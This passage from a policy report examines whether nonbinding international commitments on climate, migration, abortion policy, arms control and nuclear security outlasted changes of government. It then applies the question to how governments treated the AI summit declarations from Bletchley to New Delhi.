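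At the November 2026 climate talks in Türkiye, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari acknowledged that the reversals had damaged partners' trust in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Her remark is weak evidence of reputational harm, because a politician who wants to rejoin the Paris Agreement has good reason to emphasise the damage, and she named nothing that other countries had withheld as a result.

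### What states, cities and firms carried on

On the day of Trump's 2017 announcement, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed the US Climate Alliance, whose members promised to pursue the country's Paris target themselves. It grew to about two dozen states. Thousands of cities, universities and companies signed a parallel pledge under the slogan "We Are Still In". The alliance continued through Biden's term and after Trump returned to office.

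These pledges are as nonbinding as any international declaration, and most of their substance is state law. California had legislated in 2016 to cut its emissions to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2030, and a group of northeastern states had capped emissions from power stations since 2009. A federal exit left those laws intact, but the Paris Agreement hadn't created them, and the states that joined the alliance were largely the ones already acting. The laws' survival is therefore better evidence about state politics than about the agreement's effect.

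Firms have been less steady. The six largest American banks left a voluntary banking climate alliance in the weeks before Trump's second inauguration, and the alliance closed later in 2025. Federal law lasted slightly longer. Trump couldn't cancel the clean energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 by executive order, but in July 2025 a Republican Congress cut short the credits for wind and solar power and kept some others, including those for batteries.

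US emissions still rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026), an Associated Press story on the UN Environment Programme's October 2026 report. The report attributes the increase to growing electricity demand and a recovery in coal power. State action may have limited the increase, but those totals alone can't show by how much.

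### Whether other countries followed

No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement during the first exit. After the second, Sadasivam's *2025* (2025) describes other countries, led by China, continuing to build renewable energy and make climate commitments. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, went further and said that all other nations were "stepping forward together" (UN Climate Change, *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy*, 2026). Part of his job is to hold the group together, so the emissions data are a better guide than his statement.

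They mostly support him so far. According to the UN Environment Programme, the rest of the 20 largest economies all cut their emissions in 2025 or slowed the growth of those emissions. The American increase equalled 70 percent of the 189 million tonnes added by the 124 countries whose emissions rose. But one year is a short test, because much of a country's emissions in 2025 depends on power stations and factories it built long before.

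The same report projects that warming will reach 2.6°C by 2100 if countries do everything they have promised, 0.1°C more than the projection a year earlier. It attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. Part of the increase is a change in accounting, because the American pledge no longer counts. The projection based on countries' current course, without their promises, stayed at 2.8°C. The report's lead author nevertheless expects the change in US policy to add about 0.1°C by 2100.

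Johan Rockström, who directs a climate research institute in Potsdam, thinks the true effect is larger, because other countries ease off when the biggest historical polluter does little. He gave no estimate. Canada's pledge under the nonbinding Copenhagen Accord is at least one clear precedent. In January 2010 it pledged to cut emissions to 17 percent below 2005 levels and stated that the figure would follow whatever target the United States enacted, but Congress enacted none. A country can thus stay in an agreement while making its own commitment depend on a state that has not acted.

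Remaining members also lose money. The United States normally pays 22 percent of the UN climate secretariat's budget, or about $21 million of the $96.5 million that Dawn reports for 2024–25. The billionaire Michael Bloomberg said his foundation would cover the gap. The secretariat continued to work because the sum was small enough for a private donor to cover.

Other states could penalise an exit more directly through trade, and they used this leverage selectively. France argued that the EU should not make trade deals with countries outside the Paris Agreement. In April 2019 it voted against opening tariff talks with the United States on those grounds, but the other EU governments outvoted it. The threat had more force with Brazil, whose president, Jair Bolsonaro, had talked of leaving the Paris Agreement during his 2018 campaign. In June 2019, as the EU and a South American bloc that includes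 Brazil were finishing a trade agreement, President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not sign it if Brazil left the Paris Agreement.

Brazil stayed in the Paris Agreement, though Macron's threat may not have been decisive, because Brazil's farm exporters also feared losing customers. Brazil still did not keep its pledge, as yearly deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021. This is the clearest case here of pressure from other states affecting a hostile successor, but it secured only formal membership.

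### The Global Compact for Migration

Bolsonaro had no comparable reason to stay in the nonbinding Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration, which sets out 23 objectives, including basic services for migrants and easier regular migration. Conectas, a Brazilian human rights group, lists Brazil among the 164 countries that accepted it in December 2018, three weeks before Bolsonaro became president. He withdrew Brazil in his second week in office. Connecticut Public (2019) quotes him as saying that he had promised in his campaign to defend national sovereignty.

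Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva reversed the withdrawal almost as fast. His government announced Brazil's return to the Global Compact on 5 January 2023, four days after he took office. It said it wanted to protect the rights of more than four million Brazilians living abroad, according to TRT World's *Brazil rejoins UN pact on dealing with refugees and migrants* (2023). UN agencies welcomed the decision in IOM's *UN Network on Migration Welcomes Brazil's Return to the Global Compact*. Brazil was still reaffirming its commitment in 2025, in its foreign ministry's press release *International Migrants Day*.

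There is no sign that other governments penalised Brazil in the four years between its leaving and rejoining the compact. They had little to withhold under the compact, since migrants' treatment in Brazil did not depend on reciprocity and no programme closed when Brazil left. Domestic law mattered more. Brazil's Migration Law of 2017, which treats migration as a human right, remained in force under Bolsonaro, and Conectas describes the return to the compact as consistent with that law.

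Bolsonaro's government also kept a large operation, started by his predecessor, to receive Venezuelans at the northern border. In December 2019 it recognised about 21,000 of them as refugees in a single decision. It had its own reasons for this, including hostility to the Venezuelan government. The government also made it easier to deport foreigners it considered dangerous. Brazil's position on the compact was a poor guide to much of its migration policy.

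Chile's government refused the compact from the outset. Foreign minister Roberto Ampuero objected that the text did not distinguish clearly between regular and irregular migrants (Chilean foreign ministry, *Chile is not going to adhere to anything that can be used*, 2018), although the compact does allow states to make that distinction. His larger worry, given in the ministry's headline, was that others could use the text against Chile. This suggests that the government expected even a nonbinding text to have some effect.

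Nine days later, Chile's foreign ministry set out principles that included respect for the rights of all migrants, regular or irregular (*Foreign Minister Ampuero announces Chile's position on the Global Compact for Migration*, 2018). That is close to what the compact asks for. *Buenas Prácticas en América del Sur*, from the UN migration agency (IOM), later used a Chilean scheme as a model of how to apply the compact. The scheme rewards employers for including migrants.

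The Chilean policies that directly affect migrants changed with the government. Gabriel Boric's left-wing administration prepared a decree to give legal status to 182,000 people. José Antonio Kast, who had campaigned on restricting immigration, took office in March 2026. Within weeks his government said it would not act on the decree, according to the *Buenos Aires Times* article *Kast's Chile axes plans to give papers to almost 200,000 migrants* (2026). Boric had left the decree as a draft, so Kast could drop it without having to repeal it.

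Belgian Prime Minister Charles Michel, who supported the compact, was the best-known leader to lose office over it. In December 2018 the largest party in his coalition left the government because he insisted on endorsing the text, and he resigned within two weeks.

### The Geneva Consensus Declaration

Of these texts, the Geneva Consensus Declaration is the closest in form to the AI declarations. The Trump administration launched it on 22 October 2020 with Brazil, Egypt, Hungary, Indonesia and Uganda, and 32 countries signed. They declared that there is no international right to abortion and that states have no obligation to finance it. They also promised to defend the family and to cooperate across the UN system.

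Eight days after taking office, Biden issued the *Memorandum on Protecting Women's Health at Home and Abroad* (2021), which instructed officials to withdraw the American signature from the Geneva Consensus Declaration and notify the other signatories. The letter, sent on 12 February and quoted by Catholic News Agency, said parts of the declaration were "not consistent with our current administration's policies". Trump's secretary of state, Rubio (2025), announced in *U.S. Renewed Membership In The Geneva Consensus Declaration* that the United States was rejoining on 24 January 2025, four days into the new term.

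Signatories had no obvious way to punish the United States for leaving, and it rejoined without penalty. Other governments' reversals were similar. The Brazilian Report records that Colombia joined the Geneva Consensus in May 2022 under a conservative president and left within months under Gustavo Petro. Agência Brasil's *Government announces Brazil's withdrawal from Geneva Consensus* (2023) dates Brazil's exit to 17 January 2023, twelve days after Lula's government had returned to the migration compact. Both decisions reversed those of the previous government.

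The declaration grew after losing its founder and most powerful member. It had 36 signatories by October 2021 and 43 by August 2026. C-Fam, an anti-abortion group that supports the declaration, reports that Biden's administration urged other members to leave, and that Guatemala, Russia and Colombia joined anyway.

The declaration depended on others to survive while the United States was out of it. Hungary, under Viktor Orbán, ran the secretariat, but C-Fam concedes that opposition from the Biden administration and the EU limited what Hungary could do. The Institute for Women's Health, a private body, also kept the declaration going. Its president, Valerie Huber, had helped design the declaration as an official in Trump's first administration.

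The secretariat returned to the United States in June 2026 (Mitchell, *New Country Joins US-Led Coalition Declaring No International Right to Abortion*, 2026). Péter Magyar had replaced Orbán as Hungary's prime minister on 9 May (Hungarian foreign ministry, *Péter Magyar is the Prime Minister of Hungary*). The timing suggests that American officials may not have wanted to leave the work with the new Hungarian government, but in its announcement HHS, the US health department, only thanked Hungary for its stewardship.

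Joining the declaration requires little change to a signatory's laws. Argentina signed in August 2026 although abortion on request has been legal there since 2020. President Javier Milei's party introduced a bill to ban it in 2024 but withdrew it after a public outcry (Cullinan, 2026, *US Assumes Control Over Global Anti-Abortion Geneva Consensus Declaration, Affirms Religious Groups*). His government has since reduced access by not paying for drugs and equipment. The signature did not require this, and a successor could restore the funding without leaving the declaration. The growing list of members therefore shows which governments sympathise with the text, but it is very little evidence of whether the text has changed their policies.

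US spending rules had much larger consequences than the declaration, and presidents reversed them just as freely. The Mexico City Policy, which Ronald Reagan announced in 1984, denies US family planning money to foreign organisations that perform or promote abortion, even if they use other funds to do so. Bill Clinton rescinded it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Barack Obama rescinded it in 2009. Trump restored and widened it in 2017, Biden revoked it in the same memorandum that withdrew the US from the declaration, and Trump reinstated it in 2025 (Federal Register, *The Mexico City Policy*, 2025). The new president reversed the policy after all six changes of party in the White House during this period. Human Rights Watch (2021) called this a "dangerous pendulum" and urged Biden to back the repeal of abortion funding restrictions in Congress. If a hostile successor can revoke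 an executive order alone, the order is no more secure than a declaration, even when it directs billions of dollars.

The declaration's organisers are recruiting countries while a friendly US government is in office. GPAHE, an American group that campaigns against extremism, reports in *U.S. Pushes Expansion of the Anti-Abortion and Anti-LGBTQ+ Geneva Consensus Declaration* (2026) that Bolivia declined an invitation and that US officials have approached Chile. Delamater's *43 Countries Have Signed a Declaration Saying There's No Right to Abortion* (2026) gives Huber's goal as 80 members by 2028, the year of the next US presidential election.

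## Nuclear and arms control commitments inherited by new leaders

When a government left the migration compact or the Geneva declaration, the other signatories lost very little. Arms control commitments usually give each side something in return, such as fewer weapons aimed at it or relief from sanctions, so a new leader who drops one can do the other parties real harm. Some nonbinding arms control commitments collapsed under the first president who opposed them, while others have been used routinely for decades.

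### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of 3.67 percent or less (weapons typically use about 90 percent), and required it to admit international inspectors. In return, the others lifted sanctions on its oil, banks and trade.

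The State Department told a congressman in November 2015 that the Iran nuclear deal consisted of "political commitments", and that its success would depend on verification and on America's ability to reimpose sanctions, not on its legal form. *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015) explains that Barack Obama waived the sanctions using discretion Congress had given presidents, and that a successor could use the same discretion to restore them. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in a resolution that "urges its full implementation" (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), but the resolution did not oblige the United States to lift its own sanctions.

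Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal, withdrew from it in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Shortly before, the American diplomat leading talks with the Europeans had treated the deal as Obama's promise rather than the country's, calling it "a political commitment by an administration that's no longer in office", according to The Algemeiner's *US Diplomat Leading Negotiations With Europe on Future of Iran Deal*.

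The other parties to the Iran nuclear deal stayed in after the United States withdrew, but they couldn't give Iran the economic benefits it had bargained for. The restored American sanctions applied to foreign companies, which risked losing access to American banks and customers if they traded with Iran. The EU forbade European companies to obey these sanctions, but the French oil company Total still left a large Iranian gas project. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to less than half a million by the summer of 2019.

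Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the United States left the nuclear deal. It exceeded the limits on both quantity and purity in July 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the deal. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and the Americans replied that they could not bind a successor. The talks failed, though other disputes contributed. Iran's demand is evidence against the theory that partners blame only the leader who broke a promise, because Iran still distrusted the United States under a friendlier president. But Iran may simply have expected Trump or someone like him to return, which is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

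Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and that September Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, less than 48 hours after American envoys had met Iran's foreign minister, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. In June 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was still demanding access to Iran's sites and information about its stockpile (Stimson Center, *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026)). Countries outside the deal also lost out when the five-yearly review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, chiefly because of differences over Iran (Adnkronos, *Hidankyo Regrets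 as Nuke Nonproliferation Talks Fail* (2026)).

The remaining members of the Paris Agreement could keep cutting emissions after the United States left, so the agreement survived. The Iran nuclear deal could not survive an American exit because US sanctions determined whether the other parties could keep their commitments.

### SALT II and the test ban

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held one. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but in 1982 he said that the United States would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

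Downs, Rocke and Barsoom doubt that Reagan gave up much by observing the treaty's limits, because they matched existing plans. One episode partly contradicts them. In 1985 a new submarine was about to put the United States over the limit of 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, and Reagan ordered the Navy to dismantle an older submarine to stay below it. This was a small sacrifice, since the older submarine was near the end of its service life. Reagan's military advisers also thought that the Soviet Union, whose missile factories were busy, could expand its arsenal faster than the United States if the limits disappeared.

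Reagan opposed SALT II, which the Senate never approved, but he observed its limits until May 1986, when he abandoned them, citing Soviet violations. That November the United States exceeded the limits by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, so Reagan observed it for roughly as long as it would have been binding.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect either, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, says every country except North Korea has observed the treaty since 1996. That overlooks the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, although neither country had signed. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but did not test. The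 United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests, so it had less to learn from new ones than its rivals did. Trump nevertheless announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and the following February an American official accused China of carrying out a secret test in 2020.

### Missile exports, cargo searches and tactical weapons

Some nonbinding arrangements have lasted through every change of party in the White House since they began. The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987, when seven Western countries announced that they would normally refuse to export missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It has no treaty and no penalties of its own. Each of its 35 current members applies the guidelines through its own export licensing, and since 1990 American law has also provided for sanctions on foreign companies that sell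 the restricted items.

The Missile Technology Control Regime has lasted partly because a country that refuses to sell missiles wants its competitors to refuse too. It also leaves each government to interpret the rules. In 2020 the Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly below 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive items, so that American manufacturers could compete with China, which is not a member, but it kept the rest of the guidelines.

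Bush started the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003. Its participants say they will use their existing legal powers to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials. It has no secretariat or budget, and has grown from 11 countries to more than 100. Obama endorsed it within three months of taking office, so the most important American handover was to a sympathetic successor. South Korea declined to join fully under a left-leaning president, then joined fully under his conservative successor in May 2009, the day after a North Korean nuclear test. Governments keep most interceptions secret, so the initiative's effect is hard to judge. In the best-known case, the 2003 seizure of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya, American officials have disagreed about whether the initiative contributed at all.

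The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were separate announcements by the American and Soviet presidents. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. By the end of the year he had lost office and the Soviet Union had dissolved, but Boris Yeltsin adopted the promises for Russia and added to them. Both governments feared losing control of small, portable weapons in a collapsing state, and the American army had little use for nuclear shells once Soviet troops were leaving central Europe.

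The two sides did not agree on any inspections. American officials have said since at least 2004 that Russia did not finish eliminating the warheads of its ground forces, and it has since deployed new short-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has about 1,794 nonstrategic warheads. That is a small fraction of the Soviet total in 1991, but Russia never promised a particular total, so the total cannot be used to judge whether it kept its word. Bush's promise is also under pressure at home, where Trump's first administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, Biden tried to cancel it, and Congress required the government to develop it.

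### The Nuclear Security Summits

The nuclear security summits are the closest precedent for the AI summits. Obama promised the first one in a speech in Prague in April 2009. Its purpose was to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, who could make a crude bomb with enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

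Laura Holgate, who ran the White House preparations, recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that governments already knew how to protect weapons-usable nuclear material but lacked the political will to make hard and often expensive decisions. Her team invited about 50 countries that together held more than 98 percent of the world's supply of this material. They met outside the UN system to avoid its negotiating habits. Senior officials known as "sherpas" prepared each meeting, and American embassies pressed other governments to bring a promise, often offering technical help in return.

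These national promises became known as "house gifts". From 2012, groups of countries also made joint promises, or "gift baskets". *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counted more than 935 national commitments, an average of 18 per country. In many of them, one country promised one action. Mexico, for example, promised to convert its research reactor to a fuel that is useless for bombs. An outsider could check that promise, but not the 2024 Seoul pledge on AI risk thresholds.

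The early record was good. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a finding that governments had carried out about 60 percent of the 2010 promises within a year. Over the six years, more than twenty new training and support centres opened, and voluntary contributions to the IAEA's nuclear security fund rose from €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016. The nonbinding summits also helped bring a stronger, binding treaty on protecting nuclear material into force in May 2016, after ratifications at least quadrupled.

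But these numbers come mostly from the governments themselves. Before the 2012 summit, states rejected a common reporting form, so each chose what to report. Kutchesfahani and colleagues relied on these reports, invited embassies to check their drafts, and did not assess whether countries had kept the joint promises.

The summits' best-known result is that only 22 countries have weapons-usable material, down from more than 50. The higher figure is a historical peak, so the drop includes removals from before 2010. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that gave up their last highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) did not attend the summits. American programmes to remove such material had been growing since 2001 and would have emptied some sites without the summits. The summits probably sped up the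 work and brought it more money, but they don't account for all 14 countries' removals.

Governments that promised to give up highly enriched uranium often finished removing it before the leader who made the promise left office. President Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine agreed at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit to give up the country's stock, and the last of it left in March 2012. He fled Ukraine less than two years later, just before Russia seized Crimea. His successors never had to decide whether to keep the promise, and reversing it would have meant acquiring new uranium.

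Promises that needed continuing effort have fared much worse. Leaders ended the nuclear security summits in April 2016, nine months before Trump took office, partly because of what Holgate calls "summit fatigue". Russia had stayed away from the last meeting. Leaders replaced the summits with action plans for five international bodies, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol. In a joint statement published in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2016), 39 governments also set up the Nuclear Security Contact Group. Senior officials would meet every year alongside the IAEA's general conference. The group's tasks, according to World Nuclear News' *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series*, included "promoting and assessing" the implementation of earlier promises, and it could recommend new summits. China and India joined, but Russia did not.

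Pomper (2016) warned in *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger*, within days of the last Nuclear Security Summit, that it had not built a strong enough framework, and he was largely right. Representatives of 139 states attended an IAEA meeting that December, but several participants thought it less successful than the summits (Arms Control Today's *IAEA Hosts Nuclear Security Meeting* (2017)). Holgate wrote in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report that the countries reviving old quarrels at the IAEA meeting were largely those that had been most active at the summits. She added that officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

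By June 2025 the Contact Group was "moribund", according to Holgate (2025) in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*. Summit participants had turned 11 joint promises into IAEA documents that any member could endorse, but most were dormant. Only one, on insider threats, had attracted new countries in the previous five years. The IAEA carried out three expert reviews of countries' nuclear security arrangements in 2024, down from five or six a year before the pandemic, and a conference that year failed to agree on conclusions. One country that had hosted a summit had said outright that its focus on nuclear security was over.

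The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, has scored countries' nuclear security since 2012. NTI (2020) found that progress had slowed sharply after substantial gains between 2012 and 2018, and it linked the slowdown to the end of the summits. NTI (2023) found nuclear security regressing for the first time. Holgate worked for NTI when it published the 2020 index, so her account and NTI's are not independent, and both come from people who wanted leaders to stay involved. Holgate's own account also supports another possible explanation, that the countries willing to give up their uranium had already done so and the rest were unwilling or unable to.

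The end of the summits is difficult to separate from the change of American president. Trump's first administration did not renounce the summit promises, and NTI's scores were still improving until 2018. The sharpest American decline came in his second term, when NTI (2026) recorded the largest fall in any country's score between two editions. The United States had suspended international cooperation, but the largest cause was the erosion of its nuclear regulator's independence as part of an effort to build reactors faster. Russia's score also fell sharply, without a change of president. According to the index, 12 other countries have improved their own security and helped others.

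A change of leader did not end the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary partnership that George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin started in 2006. It grew to 89 countries under three American presidents and stopped only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its replacement has 63 members and does not include Russia, China or India, according to NTI's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index*.

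Apart from the removals, the most durable result may be a change in practice. Holgate reports that all new research reactors now use low-enriched fuel, which can't be used in a bomb, although no international agreement requires it. Once suppliers and engineers had adopted this fuel, governments did not need to keep renewing the promise.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 shows how people outside government can use a nonbinding text. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 European states signed it. The Soviet leadership wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in exchange it agreed to provisions on human rights and contact between people, some of them fairly specific. For instance, governments promised to deal with requests to reunite families in a humanitarian spirit and to keep the fees moderate, so a family whose request had failed could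 point to the sentence its government was ignoring.

Soviet newspapers printed the text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few others founded a group in Moscow to collect evidence of violations and send it to the other signatories. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 cited the Final Act alongside two UN human rights treaties. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and the signatories held long review meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna.

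For its first ten years, the Helsinki Final Act hardly restrained the Soviet government. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp in 1978, and the few members of his group who were still free disbanded it in 1982. Gorbachev's government released Orlov in 1986 and soon loosened many restrictions. By then the economy was in trouble, and Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West for reasons unrelated to the Act. The Act probably influenced the demands he faced more than it influenced his decision to reform.

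The American position changed more clearly. Reagan had opposed the Final Act in 1975 because he thought it conceded eastern Europe to the Soviet Union. As president, he found it useful against the Soviets. He kept the United States in the review process, and his delegation in Madrid used the text to raise the cases of individual prisoners.

### Binding treaties that governments also left

Binding arms treaties have survived hostile leaders less well than they should have if legal obligation were what kept commitments alive. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles, and it left six months later. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a weapons treaty that had never taken effect. Russia did not punish the United States much, because the two countries had signed a new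 treaty on cutting their arsenals a few weeks before the exit.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles. In 2014 Obama's administration accused Russia of violating it but stayed in. Trump withdrew the United States in 2019, after the required six months' notice. In 2020 he also withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal, and the administration gave none. Biden did not rejoin either treaty, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021.

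New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 after Trump declined a Russian proposal to keep observing its limits. Schneider (2026) defends that decision in *No Extension of the New START Treaty* on the grounds that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023. He quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, who argued that an extension would not have been beneficial, even if legally possible, because the limits did not cover China's growing arsenal.

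Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in mid-2025 that they would leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared a Russian attack. Their exits did not depend on leaders hostile to the treaty. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines by the end of 2015 to comply with the convention. As with uranium, this made a reversal more expensive, but Finland could replace the mines because they are cheap and easy to make.

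### Legal form or continuing benefit

| Commitment | Binding? | How long governments observed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | No | Under 3 years, until the US exit | A new president thought the terms too weak |
| SALT II | Signed, never ratified | 7 years | Reagan decided that Soviet violations had removed its value |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No | 39 years so far | The US loosened the rules on drones |
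| Tactical weapons pledges | No | 35 years so far, with doubts about Russia | Russia kept or rebuilt some types |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Yes | 30 years | The US wanted national missile defences |
| INF Treaty | Yes | 31 years | Russia deployed a missile that the US said broke the limits |
| Open Skies Treaty | Yes | 18 years, until the US exit | The US accused Russia of restricting flights |
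| New START | Yes | 12 years by Russia, 15 by the US | The war in Ukraine, then concern about China |
| Landmine convention | Yes | 13 to 22 years by the five states that left | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

Whether a commitment is legally binding predicts these outcomes poorly. The shortest-lived and longest-lived commitments in the table are both nonbinding, and legal obligation did not stop any listed government that had decided to leave. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the durations show only that a nonbinding commitment can outlast a binding one.

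The binding form of treaties gave some opponents of withdrawal stronger grounds to object. In 1985 Reagan's administration reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow tests of space-based defences. Senators pointed to what the government had told them when they approved the treaty, and Congress refused to pay for tests that violated the earlier interpretation. Opponents of leaving the Iran deal in 2018 could not make the same argument because the Senate had never approved it. The treaties' notice periods also gave partners six months to prepare, while American sanctions on Iran began to return three months after Trump's announcement.

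Whether a commitment still benefits a state explains more, but this reasoning is easily circular, because one can always infer that a surviving commitment must have been useful. It needs evidence from before the decision to keep or leave the commitment. That evidence is clear for the landmine convention, since the threat from Russia rose in 2022 and the states that left were all near Russia. Reagan's advisers had likewise judged that the SALT II limits held back the Soviet Union more than the United States. The Contact Group also fits, since its members lost nothing measurable when it stopped working.

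Inspectors reported the same facts about the Iran nuclear deal to Obama and to Trump, but the two presidents disagreed about whether its limits on Iran were worth lifting sanctions. A commitment can therefore keep producing the benefits one government signed it for and still lose its value when the next government wants something else. The missile regime and the tactical weapons pledges avoided this problem for decades because Republican and Democratic presidents wanted much the same things from them.

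## What AI signatories said and signed after their governments changed

The AI declarations date back only three years, but by September 2026 at least 11 of the 28 countries at Bletchley had a new leader. In eight of those countries, the new leader came from a different party.

The table shows what each government signed or declined after its leadership changed. The Paris statement came from the AI summit held there in February 2025, and the Paris Call is a different text from November 2026. For the September Call, also from 2026, the table counts only governments that signed at launch. It mentions the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 only for the two governments that had declined the Paris statement a year earlier, because most of the others had no refusal to reverse.

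| Country | New leader | Different party? | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Donald Trump, January 2025 | Yes | Declined the Paris statement, endorsed New Delhi, signed neither 2026 call |
| United Kingdom | Keir Starmer, July 2024; Andy Burnham, by September 2026 | Yes, in 2024 | Declined the Paris statement, endorsed New Delhi, signed the Paris Call |
| South Korea | Lee Jae-myung, June 2025 | Yes | Joined the US-led Pax Silica group, signed neither 2026 call |
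| Canada | Mark Carney, March 2025 | No | Signed the September Call and the Paris Call |
| Germany | Friedrich Merz, May 2025 | Yes | Signed the September Call |
| Japan | Shigeru Ishiba, October 2024; Sanae Takaichi, October 2025 | No | Signed the Paris statement and the Paris Call, joined Pax Silica |
| Netherlands | Dick Schoof, July 2024; Rob Jetten, February 2026 | Yes | Signed the Paris statement, the September Call and the Paris Call |
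| Ireland | Simon Harris, April 2024; Micheál Martin, January 2025 | Yes, in 2025 | Signed the Paris statement and the September Call |
| Singapore | Lawrence Wong, May 2024 | No | Signed the Seoul Declaration, the Paris statement and the September Call |
| Indonesia | Prabowo Subianto, October 2024 | Yes | Signed the Paris statement |
| Chile | José Antonio Kast, March 2026 | Yes | Signed neither 2026 call |

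Some of these changes were smaller than they look. Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats stayed in the German government as Merz's junior partner. Ireland's two largest governing parties swapped the office of prime minister. Jetten had been a minister in the Dutch government that took part in the Bletchley summit. Only the American successor was plainly hostile to the declaration's aims.

### The United States from 2025 to 2026

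Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. This was the nearest American equivalent to the Bletchley participants' agenda item on greater transparency from developers. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, when he rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days later he told officials to find and undo anything done under the order that hindered American dominance in AI.

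No other government seems to have called the revocation of Biden's order a breach of the Bletchley Declaration. The case would have been hard to make, because the participants had accepted that their approaches might differ and the order did not depend on the declaration. The revocation does show that the declaration did not protect the order. Like the abortion funding rules that each new president reverses, the order lasted only as long as Biden's party held the White House.

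The Paris summit followed three weeks later, on 10 and 11 February. About 60 countries, including China, signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States declined. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation.

The statement that the United States refused to sign in Paris was mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. It commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits in passing and did not mention catastrophic risk. Refusing to sign it was therefore not a rejection of Bletchley, although Vance's speech did reject much of the thinking behind that summit. The statement also contained no proposals on thresholds for severe risk, so the only Seoul pledge with a deadline lapsed.

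A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, whose adoption the Indian state broadcaster reported on 21 February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes a nonbinding agreement adopted by 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China. Judging by the list of signatories alone, the United States appears to have resumed its support for such declarations.

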